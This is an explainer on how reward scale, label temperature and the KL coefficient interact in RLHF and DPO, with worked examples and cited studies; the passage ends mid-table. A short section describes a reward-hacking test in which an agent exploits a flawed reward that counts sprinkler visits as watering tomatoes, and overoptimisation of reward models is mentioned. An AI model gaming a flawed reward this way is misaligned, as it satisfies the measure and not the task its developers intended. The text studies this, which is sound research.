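# How reward scale and temperature settings affect reinforcement learning from human feedback

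## What are the reward scale and the temperature in learning from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system, usually a large language model, on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour, such as a clear summary or a tactful reply, but cannot write a formula for it. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a network that assigns a single number to any response. They then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of "post-training", alongside imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers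 a program can check.

A reward model's output has no natural unit. A reward of 3 means little until you compare it with another response's reward, and even then someone has to decide what counts as a large difference. The reward scale is the size of these differences, so multiplying every reward by a number c multiplies the scale by c. The label temperature, written s, is the amount of noise that developers assume in the annotators' choices. Most papers set s to 1 without discussing the choice.

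### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Learning from human preferences starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. In reinforcement learning, this model is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The action here is a whole response y to a prompt x, and π(y|x) is its probability. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. In the standard set-up, a complete episode is one prompt and one response, with one reward at the end. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples for the imitation stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

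Developers use comparisons instead of expert-written answers because relative judgments are often easier to collect, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. However, an annotator who picks A over B does not report how much better A is, so developers need a statistical model that links choices to numbers.

The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r/s), where r is the reward, and dividing top and bottom by p_A gives

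P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B)/s), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference r_A − r_B is the reward gap. The rewards affect the probability only through this gap, so adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, traces s to random error in how annotators perceive rewards. Suppose an annotator perceives each response's reward plus an error, and the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of width s. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution of the same width, so the chance that the better response looks better is σ(gap/s). The annotator picks the better response almost every time when s is near zero, and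 the choice approaches a coin toss as s grows. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's model, a slightly different curve in which s also divides the gap.

Suppose 90% of the annotators who see responses A and B prefer A. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces this share when σ(gap/s) = 0.9, where the gap is the reward for A minus the reward for B. Solving for the gap gives s·ln(0.9/0.1) = s·ln 9, which is about 2.20 at s = 1 and 4.39 at s = 2. For a given s, the fitted gap is the same whether nine in ten annotators firmly prefer A or every annotator is unsure and would choose A nine times in ten.

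Developers find the rewards by maximum likelihood. For each comparison, with w for the response that the annotator chose and l for the one the annotator rejected, they compute the logistic loss

loss = −log σ((r_w − r_l)/s)

and adjust the reward model to make its average over the data as small as possible. The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that reads off one number at the end of the response, and according to Lambert developers mostly train it for a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. In the example, with a gap of 2.20 and s = 1, each vote for A costs −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 and each vote for B costs −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303. The 90/10 average is 0.325. No other gap does better: the slope of the average loss is proportional to σ(gap/s) − 0.9, which is zero only where the predicted share equals the observed one.

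Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the loss, so their level is arbitrary. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work shifted the rewards to have a mean of zero, which fixes their level but not their spread. They also prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, but this guarantee doesn't cover multiplying the rewards by a constant.

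### Training a policy on the reward

In the second stage the developers hold the reward model fixed and train the policy to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy π. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference policy π_ref, as measured by KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as their probabilities diverge. Rafailov and colleagues use the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

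The KL coefficient λ is the minimum reward that each additional nat of KL divergence must add to be worthwhile, where a nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. The first stage determines the scale of the rewards, so a λ of 0.1 is strict when rewards are small and lax when they are large.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

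π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/λ)/Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = λ·log(π*/π_ref) + λ·log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives λ·log Z − λ·KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

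For two responses A and B to the same prompt, Z cancels, and the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by exp(gap/λ). Suppose in the running example that A and B are the only possible responses, that the reference policy produces them equally often, and that λ = 1. With a gap of ln 9, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, and the trained policy gives A 90% of the time. The method isn't designed to match the annotators' 90%, but it does so here because λ and s are equal.

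Nobody computes π* this way for a real language model, because Z(x) sums over every text the model could write. Developers instead approach the maximum by sampling. A policy gradient method draws responses from the current policy and adjusts the parameters to make each one more or less probable in proportion to its score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several such steps on each batch and removes the incentive to push any probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. It also trains a second network, the value function, and measures results against that network's predictions. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has no value function and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's limit on the ratio, but scores each response by subtracting the mean reward of all the responses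 sampled for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards.

The algorithms also differ in where they put the penalty. PPO and RLOO normally subtract it from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, so its division by the standard deviation touches the reward and not the penalty. Lambert adds that many developers who train reasoning models on checkable problems now switch the KL penalty off altogether. Where it stays on, the plain policy gradient shows how directly the reward acts. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, work it out, and the factor that multiplies the update for each sampled response is

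r(x,y) − λ·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The size of the update depends directly on the size of the reward, so a ranking of the responses would not be enough to compute the update.

### Skipping the reward model

Wang and colleagues note that, with PPO, the two-stage pipeline keeps four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value function) and needs fresh samples at every step. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons in a single stage. Its derivation uses only the formulas above.

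Take the exact solution in the form already solved for the reward, r = λ·log(π*/π_ref) + λ·log Z(x), and subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. Both share the prompt, so the awkward Z(x) drops out and the reward gap becomes

r_w − r_l = λ·Δ, with Δ = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

Δ is the log-ratio margin. It measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference policy does. Putting λ·Δ in place of the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model gives

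P(w preferred to l) = σ(λ·Δ/s) = σ(β·Δ), where β = λ/s.

The DPO loss is then −log σ(β·Δ), averaged over the comparisons. Computing it requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to responses already in the dataset, without a reward model or sampling. The substitution loses little generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form using some policy, up to the harmless prompt-dependent shift.

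In the running example, the best fit has β·Δ = ln 9, so the margin is Δ = 2.20/β. With λ = s = 1, the margin is 2.20 and the odds change ninefold, which matches the result of the two-stage route. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the best-fitting margin is 22, though training may not reach it.

The coefficient β combines two quantities, λ and s. Kruzhilov stresses that the comparisons provide information only about the ratio λ/s. For example, a run with λ = 0.1 and s = 1 has the same loss for every policy as a run with λ = 0.2 and s = 2. Determining which quantity has changed requires information from outside the comparisons, such as a fixed convention for the size of the reward.

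### One letter with several meanings

Papers use inconsistent notation, especially for β. Rafailov and colleagues, Lambert, and Wang and colleagues use it for the KL coefficient. This causes no confusion in the DPO paper, because the noise level is 1 and the KL and DPO coefficients are equal. Kruzhilov writes λ for the KL coefficient and interprets β as an inverse noise level because, at a fixed λ, more decisive annotators mean a smaller noise level s and a larger β.

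On either reading, a larger β means a smaller best-fitting margin for the same votes. As a KL coefficient, a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. On the other reading, a larger β means less noise in the labels, which can seem like a reason to trust them more and move the policy further. But if annotators make few errors and still split 90 to 10, the two responses must be close in quality. The reward gap s·ln 9 is then small and justifies only a small change in the policy.

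"Temperature" can also be ambiguous. The sampling temperature controls how random a language model's generated text is by dividing the model's raw scores for the next word before they become probabilities. It affects which responses appear during training and how noisy the updates are, but it is not a term in the Bradley–Terry model or in the policy objective. The symbol λ adds to the confusion because it occupies the place in exp(r/λ) that temperature has in similar physics formulas. The table gives each symbol a single meaning, whatever letter the original papers use.

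| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| r | reward | the number that the reward model assigns to a response |
| s | label temperature | the noise level in the preference model, usually 1 |
| π, π_ref | policy, reference policy | the model in training, and the frozen model it started from |
| λ | KL coefficient | the weight of the penalty on drift, often written β elsewhere |
| β | DPO coefficient | λ/s, the single setting in the DPO loss |
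| Δ | log-ratio margin | how much more the policy favours the chosen response than the reference does, in log-probability |

### Two stages, two responses to scale

Fitting the reward and training the policy both depend on the reward gap. The logistic loss depends on gap/s through a curve that flattens out, so a moderate error in the gap has little effect, whereas the optimal policy depends exponentially on gap/λ.

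Suppose a second reward model puts the gap between A and B at 3 instead of 2.20, with s = 1 as before. Its average loss on the example is 0.349, compared with 0.325 for the first model. Both models have the same preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that a reward model ranks correctly, because both score A above B. But at λ = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by 9 under the first model and by 20 under the second. If A and B start at even odds, B makes up one in ten responses under the first model and about one in twenty-one under the second.

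## Why do preference labels not determine the scale of the reward?

Preference labels determine neither the level nor the scale of the reward. Adding the same constant to the rewards of both responses does not change the gap between them, so the labels cannot determine the level. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

Multiplying every reward and the label temperature s by the same positive number c leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the probability depends only on gap/s, and (c × gap)/(c × s) = gap/s. No number of labels can therefore distinguish the original rewards and temperature from the scaled ones. The labels identify only the ratio r/s, again up to a constant for each prompt. Setting s = 1 is a choice of unit, like measuring in metres instead of feet.

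The labels determine the ratios between reward gaps, but not their absolute sizes. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B and 75% prefer C to D, the gaps are s·ln 9 and s·ln 3, where s is the reward scale, so the A–B gap is twice the C–D gap for any value of s. Finding the absolute sizes requires information from outside the labels. For example, if developers define the A–B gap as one unit, then s is 1/ln 9, or about 0.46, and the C–D gap is 0.5.

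Only the ambiguity in scale affects the optimal policy, which depends on how large the rewards are relative to the KL penalty but does not change when a constant is added to every reward.

### What comparisons can identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of a reward function can be recovered from unlimited data of each kind. Their setting is more general than one prompt and one response. An agent moves through a series of states and earns a reward at each step. The return of a trajectory (a whole sequence of steps) is the sum of those rewards, with later steps counting for less. Annotators compare trajectories, and the same logistic curve, applied to the difference in return, gives the chance that they choose one over another. The paper expresses the noise as an inverse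 temperature, which is 1/s in the notation used here.

Suppose that s is known and that annotators can compare fragments of any length, including an empty fragment with no steps. The comparisons then determine the reward of every step that can occur. The proof is short. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so if a share P of annotators prefers a single step to the empty fragment, inverting the logistic curve gives

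r = s·ln(P/(1 − P)).

The empty fragment supplies a zero point, which removes even the ambiguity in level.

Comparisons of complete trajectories have no such zero point, so they determine the returns only up to one additive constant. The rewards of individual steps have slightly more freedom, because they can shift in ways that cancel out along the trajectory. Preference labels for language models are of this weaker kind, since annotators compare whole responses. These labels determine slightly less than the comparisons in Skalse and colleagues, which can be between trajectories with different starting states and so leave a single constant for all returns. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant free for each prompt.

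Both theorems take s as given. The formula in the proof multiplies ln(P/(1 − P)), which comes from the data, by s. If s is unknown, every positive value of s therefore yields a different reward function that fits the data equally well.

Annotators who always chose the better response would provide even less information about scale. Their labels would give only an order, which stays the same when the rewards are multiplied by any positive number. Sometimes the labels don't even determine the ratios of the rewards. For example, if an environment has only two possible steps, one with a positive reward and one with a reward of zero, any positive value for the first would produce the same order. Noisy labels are more informative than perfect ones because the rate of mistakes is the only thing in the labels that reflects how far apart two responses are. Skalse and colleagues caution that inferring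 this gap relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the gap.

Asking annotators to choose between gambles would reveal more about the reward, but not its overall scale. For example, they could choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. Indifference would mean that B's reward is halfway between those of A and C, so such choices could determine the ratios of the reward gaps even without noise in the annotators' answers.

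Any continuous noise model under which labels carry information about the reward must assume something about the reward's scale, so developers cannot avoid that assumption by switching to another such model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this for demonstrations, where the data are an agent's actions instead of comparisons. Suppose the predicted behaviour changes continuously with the reward but stays the same when you multiply the reward by a positive number. You could then shrink any reward function towards zero without changing the predicted behaviour. Since every reward function shrinks to the same zero function, the model would have to predict the same behaviour for all of them. The same argument works for comparisons, where the labels would then carry no information about the reward.

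Whether it matters that the labels leave the reward's scale undetermined depends on how developers use the reward. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change which policy maximises expected return. Skalse and colleagues show that it can change the best policy when the policy also earns a bonus of fixed weight for randomness. Scale also matters in RLHF, because the KL penalty is equivalent to this bonus, apart from a constant, when the reference policy makes all responses equally likely.

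### Noisier labels look like smaller gaps

Doubling the label temperature s has the same effect on the labels as halving every reward gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a pair that annotators label correctly 90% of the time. At s = 1, the pair's reward gap is ln 9. With the same gap at s = 2, the probability of a correct label falls to σ(ln 9/2) = σ(ln 3) = 75%. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so 9:1 becomes 3:1. Similarly, 99% accuracy drops to about 91%, and 60% drops to 55%.

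A developer who assumes a temperature of s = 1 when the annotators' true temperature is 2 will learn a reward with half the correct scale, but the reward model will fit the labels just as well as it would with the correct temperature.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested noisier labels. Their method uses comparisons to learn a correction to a handwritten reward function. In the test, an agent had to water tomatoes in a small gridworld, and a flaw in the handwritten reward made the tomatoes look watered whenever the agent visited a sprinkler. A program generated the labels from the true reward at different temperatures, while the loss for fitting the correction had no temperature setting, which amounts to assuming s = 1. The trained policy did as well at a temperature of 1.1 as at 1, but worse at 2. The first result is unsurprising, since raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 only lowers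 a 90% preference probability to 88%.

The drop at a temperature of 2 has two possible causes. The labels imply smaller reward gaps, and each label carries less information. When the temperature doubles, developers need about four times as many labels to estimate the gap between two responses of nearly equal quality with the same precision, and about twice as many for the 90% pair. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. It also used one toy environment and simulated labels, so it is weak evidence about how noise in human labels affects training.

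### What sets the scale in practice

Even after developers fix s = 1, the labels determine the scale only if each pair, or a group of similar pairs, has many labels. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair. If a pair has ten labels split nine to one, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. If it has one label, the preferred response has 100% of the votes, and no finite gap gives a predicted probability of 100%. The loss for that pair, ln(1 + e^(−gap)), therefore keeps falling as the gap grows, without reaching zero. It is 0.105 at a gap of 2.2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

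If a reward model has limited flexibility and must give similar rewards to similar responses, conflicting labels on similar pairs keep the reward gap finite, much as repeated, conflicting labels on a single pair would. A large network may be able to fit nearly every label separately. Once it ranks every training pair as the annotators did, doubling all the rewards lowers the loss on every pair, so the loss has no minimum. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes predicted probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models.

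In practice the gap doesn't grow without limit, because training stops. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is the predicted probability that the rejected response is preferred, which shrinks as the gap grows. In an idealised case where the gap starts at zero and follows this slope, it grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. It reaches 2.2 after about 10 units of time, 5 after about 150, and 10 after about 22,000. A real network changes all its gaps at once and may move faster or slower, but the final scale still depends on the learning rate and on when the developers stop. They usually train for a single pass, which Lambert describes as a guard against overfitting. This also limits the scale, but not to a deliberately chosen value.

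Preference accuracy does not measure the scale of the reward. Four reward models could each rank the same 75% of held-out comparisons correctly, even if each model used a different fixed gap between the rewards for the two responses in a pair.

| Size of every reward gap | Preference accuracy | Predicted probability that annotators choose the higher-scoring response | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
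| 0.5 | 75% | 62% | 0.599 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 75% | 0.562 |
| 2 | 75% | 88% | 0.627 |
| 4 | 75% | 98% | 1.018 |

The models with gaps of 0.5 and 2 differ fourfold in scale, yet they have the same accuracy and their losses differ by less than 0.03. Held-out loss is more useful than accuracy here because it is lowest at a gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, where the predicted probability matches the share of correct rankings. Developers can therefore use it to detect a reward model whose gaps have grown too large for s = 1. But the minimum is shallow, and a developer who compares models by accuracy alone won't see it.

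Initialisation affects the scale too. Hong and colleagues follow a common convention by drawing the weights of the reward model's final layer at random from a normal distribution with variance 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of values in the network's internal summary of a response. If those values are about 1 in size, the rewards start with a standard deviation of about 1. Two similar responses have similar summaries, so the gap between their rewards starts smaller. Training then adds to or reverses these random gaps, and some of the starting scale may remain after a short run.

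Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gives the loss a minimum at a finite reward gap. In the simplest case, one weight w is also the reward gap for a pair with a single label, and the penalty adds (a/2)·w² to the loss. The gap that minimizes the loss is about 1.6 with a = 0.1, 3.4 with a = 0.01 and 5.2 with a = 0.001, so a hundredfold reduction in a roughly triples the gap. In a real network, the effect also depends on the size of the internal values that the weights multiply, so the same decay setting can produce different reward scales in different models.

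With label smoothing, developers train the model as if each label had a small probability e of being wrong. This limits the reward gap that a single label can produce. The loss for one label is lowest when the gap is ln((1 − e)/e), which is 2.20 for e = 10% and 4.60 for e = 1%. The smoothing rate is another assumption about noise, and smoothing at 1% doesn't correct for annotators whose real error rate on a pair is 30%.

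### A Bayesian limit on the gap

Hong and colleagues build a similar ceiling into the reward model. Their model takes a few example comparisons as input, so users can steer its preferences without retraining it. For each response, it produces a utility, which serves as the reward, and a confidence score. For a pair of responses, the utilities and confidence scores define a Beta distribution over the probability that annotators prefer the chosen response. The mean of this distribution is σ(utility gap), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the confidence scores control how narrow it is.

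The training loss has a term that favours the observed label and a penalty, with weight k, for moving the Beta distribution away from a uniform one. The penalty is a KL divergence, but it concerns beliefs about a label and has nothing to do with the drift of the policy. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a single pair has one minimum, and that with the uniform starting distribution the mean there is

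(1 + 1/k)/(2 + 1/k).

The corresponding odds are 1 + 1/k to 1, so the best utility gap is ln(1 + 1/k). The starting distribution acts like one imaginary vote for each response, and the observed label adds 1/k votes for the winner. With k = 0.1, the count is 11 to 1 and the gap is 2.40. With k = 0.5 the gap is 1.10, and with k = 1 it is 0.69. The gap stays finite because the penalty pushes back harder as the mean approaches 1, in inverse proportion to the remaining distance, while the opposing push from the ordinary loss weakens.

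The limit is still a convention. Label smoothing at 8.3% gives the same best gap as k = 0.1, and neither method uses information about the true scale. If k is instead a base weight of 0.1 divided by the number of example comparisons, 16 examples raise the limit to ln 161, or about 5.1. The advantage over an ordinary reward model is that developers choose the limit openly. However, the theorem assumes that each pair's outputs can be set independently, so a network that shares parameters across many pairs may reach a different gap.

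To test whether the penalty matters, Hong and colleagues reversed a varying share of the example comparisons and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. With 32 examples, the average mismatch between the two shares on a safety dataset was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same format and 0.25 for the Bayesian model without the penalty. Adding a constant penalty to the Bayesian model lowered the mismatch to 0.14, and a penalty that weakened as examples accumulated lowered it to 0.10. The improvement therefore came from the penalty, not from the Beta distribution alone. The experiment doesn't measure the reward scale, because the mismatch depends only on which response scores higher and doubling every utility would leave it unchanged.

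A second experiment provides equally indirect evidence. A policy trained with the Bayesian reward model solved 53.8% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, against 51.4% for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. Raising the base weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the Bayesian result to 50.2%. However, the policies were trained with GRPO, which divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation and so cancels any uniform change of scale. The two reward models also had different base networks. The first policy's higher score may come from its reward model ranking the answers better.

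### When one temperature is wrong

If every annotator has the same temperature but developers assume the wrong value, the learned reward gap equals the true gap multiplied by the assumed temperature and divided by the true temperature. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a standard model of demonstrations, a wrong temperature likewise only rescales the learned reward, so the reward still ranks all policies by expected return in the correct order. Developers who then add a KL penalty can undo the error by changing the KL coefficient in the same proportion. This is the best argument for the s = 1 convention, since developers usually have to tune that coefficient anyway.

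The defence fails when the temperature s varies between annotators. Suppose half the annotators are careful, with s = 0.5, and half are hasty, with s = 2. For a true gap of 1, the careful annotators choose the better response 88% of the time and the hasty ones 62%, which averages to 75%. Fitting a model with s = 1 to that average gives a gap of 1.11. For a true gap of 3, the average is 91% and the fitted gap is 2.28, so the fitted gap only roughly doubles when the true gap triples. A different single value of s would multiply both fitted gaps by the same factor, so it couldn't restore the ratio.

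Variation between prompts is worse, because it can change which policy the learned reward ranks higher. Suppose the careful annotators label prompt 1, where the true gap is 1, and the hasty annotators label prompt 2, where the true gap is 2. The fitted gaps are 2 and 1, respectively. If the prompts are equally common, a policy that improves only the answer to prompt 2 is better than one that improves only the answer to prompt 1, but the learned reward ranks them the other way round. It still gives the better answer to each prompt the higher reward. The theorems on demonstrations show the same pattern. The inferred reward has the correct optimal policies under any noise model in which the best action remains the most likely one, but it ranks all policies correctly only if the error is confined to a single shared temperature. Skalse and Abate also cite Chan and colleagues, who found in 2021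 experiments that wrong models of human behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them.

Pairs of responses also differ in how hard they are to judge. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for annotators disagreeing when two responses are close in quality, but not when the difference is large and hard to see, as between a correct program and one with a subtle but serious bug. If annotators split 60 to 40 on such a pair, the fitted reward gap is only 0.41, the same as for two almost equally good programs with that split.

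The labels can reveal some of this variation. If careful and hasty annotators label the same pairs many times, the log-odds of their votes will differ by a constant factor equal to the ratio of their temperatures, which is four in the example above. Differences in difficulty are harder to recover because a pair's votes depend only on gap/s. A hard pair with a large gap and an easy pair with a small one can produce identical labels, so methods that learn a separate scale for each comparison need a further assumption to tell them apart.

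## What does a change of scale do to the trained policy?

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient λ by c. The objective for the scaled reward is

c·E[r] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = c·(E[r] − (λ/c)·KL(π ‖ π_ref)),

and the factor c outside the bracket doesn't affect which policy maximises it. If a reward model's gaps come out twice as large as usual, perhaps because its training ran longer, the developers have in effect halved λ without touching it.

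In the running example, the reference policy picks A and B equally often, the reward gap is ln 9, and the optimal odds of A against B are exp(gap/λ).

| Reward multiplied by | λ | Odds of A against B | Probability of A | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3:1 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 9:1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 81:1 | 0.988 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 81:1 | 0.988 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.5 billion:1 | almost 1 | 0.69 |

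Doubling the reward squares the odds. As the reward scale grows, the KL divergence levels off at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is the divergence of a policy that always picks A from a reference policy that picks A half the time. In general, the maximum is −ln of the probability that the reference policy gives to the highest-scoring response. A language model gives any particular long response a tiny probability, so its maximum is very high.

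Scale matters most when the reference policy rarely produces the better response. Suppose it picks A, the better response, once in 1,000 times and B otherwise. At λ = 1, the optimal policy picks A 0.9% of the time. That rises to 7.5% if the reward is doubled, 42% if it is tripled, and 87% if it is quadrupled.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the reward has no upper bound. The responses are points on a plane, the reference policy is a set of bell-shaped clusters, and the reward is a point's horizontal position. The exact solution shifts each cluster to the right by its horizontal variance divided by λ. As λ approaches zero, the policy moves right without limit and loses the structure of the reference.

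If the rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation v, the optimal policy's average reward is v²/λ higher than the reference policy's, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is v²/(2λ²). Doubling the reward scale doubles the gain, measured in the original units, and quadruples the KL divergence. Eliminating λ gives gain = v·√(2·KL), so each additional nat of KL divergence adds less reward than the one before.

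### Inverse temperature in soft actor-critic

The number that multiplies the reward in the exponent, here 1/λ, is the policy's inverse temperature. Researchers studied it in general reinforcement learning before they used RLHF on chatbots. Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018, rewards an agent for the randomness of its actions as well as for the task. If λ is the weight of that bonus, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total reward and bonus the agent can expect after the action. When the weight is fixed at 1, the reward scale is the inverse temperature, so larger rewards make the agent less random.

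In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) derive the same form for an agent that learns from comparisons without a reward model. They assume that annotators prefer one action to another with probability σ(β·(difference in Q)), so β is 1/s in the notation used here. Their loss is −log σ(α·(difference in log-probability)), averaged over the comparisons, where the developer chooses α. They prove that the policy minimising this loss is proportional to exp((β/α)·Q), which is also the soft actor-critic solution for λ = α/β.

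The policy's inverse temperature is the ratio β/α, where β describes the annotators and α is chosen by the developer. The comparisons determine only the product β·Q, so the developer controls how decisive the policy is through α alone.

### Training stops before the optimum

The exact solution gives the end point of training, but real runs end earlier, and scale also affects how fast the policy moves. Let z be the log-odds of A against B in the running example. Under plain gradient ascent in very small steps, z changes at the rate

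P(A)·P(B)·(gap − λ·z).

The policy stops changing at z = gap/λ, the exact solution. Doubling the gap leads to the same end point as halving λ, but the policy reaches it in half the time.

The factor P(A)·P(B) shrinks as B becomes rare, because a policy that almost never produces B gets little information from comparing it with A. The reward variance contains the same factor, which is why low variance slows training. With λ = 0.1, the odds of A over B reach 10:1 after about 7 units of time, 1,000:1 after about 630 and 1,000,000:1 after about 1.1 million. The optimum is 3.5 billion to one, which no practical run would reach.

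Removing the penalty would shorten the time to reach 10:1 only from 7.1 units to 6.6. Once λ is small, the length of the run largely determines the policy, and reducing λ further has little effect. Changing the reward scale still matters under plain gradient ascent because it changes the speed of training.

### Which effects the optimiser cancels

Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. Multiplying the whole objective by ten multiplies both quantities by ten, so the step stays almost the same. The factors of ten don't cancel exactly because Adam adds a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸, to the denominator.

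Multiplying only the reward changes its balance with the KL penalty, and Adam can't undo this because it receives only the sum of the two gradients. Suppose that, for one parameter, the reward contributes a gradient of +2 and the KL penalty a gradient of −3. The sum is −1, so the update moves the policy back towards the reference. If both terms grow tenfold, the sum is −10 and Adam takes the same step. If only the reward grows tenfold, the sum is +17 and the step goes the other way.

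In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) rescaled their rewards after the experiments. They argued that doing so beforehand would probably not have changed the reinforcement learning, since Adam ignores the scale of the loss. The argument holds for their main runs, where the reward was the whole objective, but it would not hold if the objective also included a KL penalty.

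Even without a penalty, Adam doesn't remove every effect of scale. PPO's value function has to predict the rewards, and Adam changes its parameters by roughly the same amount per step whether the errors are large or small. If the rewards grow a hundredfold, the predictions take longer to reach the right size, and until they do, the policy's updates use a poor baseline. Some developers also use a shared network for the policy and the value function and add their losses together. Multiplying the rewards by c then multiplies the policy loss by c but the value function's squared error by about c², which changes the relative weight of the two losses.

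Reward scale also affects how often clipping takes effect. PPO's limit on the probability ratio doesn't depend on the reward, although larger gradients can make the policy reach it sooner. Other limits are set in absolute units. Many developers cap the overall size of the gradient, and a larger reward makes more batches hit that cap. Some PPO implementations also cap how far a value prediction can move in one update. A cap of 0.2 hardly matters when rewards are around 0.1 but slows the value function's learning when they are around 10.

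A small experiment by Khorasani and colleagues shows that changing α can affect the optimal policy and the optimiser's progress towards it differently. They used simulated comparisons to train an agent to collect rewards in a gridworld. At α = 1 the agent learned almost nothing, values from 0.2 to 0.6 worked better, and 0.001 worked best. Performance dropped again at 10⁻⁸, which they attribute to an overly random policy. However, by their own theorem, a smaller α makes the optimal policy less random. A likelier explanation is that the gradient of the loss is proportional to α, and at 10⁻⁸ it was too small to move the policy far from its random start.

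### Reward scale in deep reinforcement learning

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied reward scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, a wider investigation into why results in the field were hard to reproduce. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to predict the value of each action and another to choose actions with high predicted values. Several earlier papers had multiplied rewards by a constant, often 0.1, because doing so improved DDPG's results.

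DDPG's objective has no KL penalty or bonus for randomness, so any effect of the reward multiplier must come from the training process. Henderson and colleagues found that the effect could be large but was inconsistent across tasks and multipliers. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, changed how the multiplier affected the results. They took this as a sign that the cause lay in deep networks and gradient-based training, and called for a more principled method than choosing a constant by hand. Some tasks badly needed such a method, since the rewards in one standard environment ran into the millions.

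### Experiments that vary the KL coefficient

Adam largely cancels a common factor, so an experiment that varies λ with the reward fixed also provides evidence about the effect of varying the reward scale with λ fixed. The value function and the absolute clipping limits are the main exceptions.

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2026) report the full results of a sweep in *KVPO*, though for a video generator, not a language model. They trained LongLive, which generates video block by block, on a combination of automatic scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. These are the results for long videos.

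| λ | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 6.34 | 1.41 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 4.96 | 1.18 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 8.02 | 1.48 | −0.14 |
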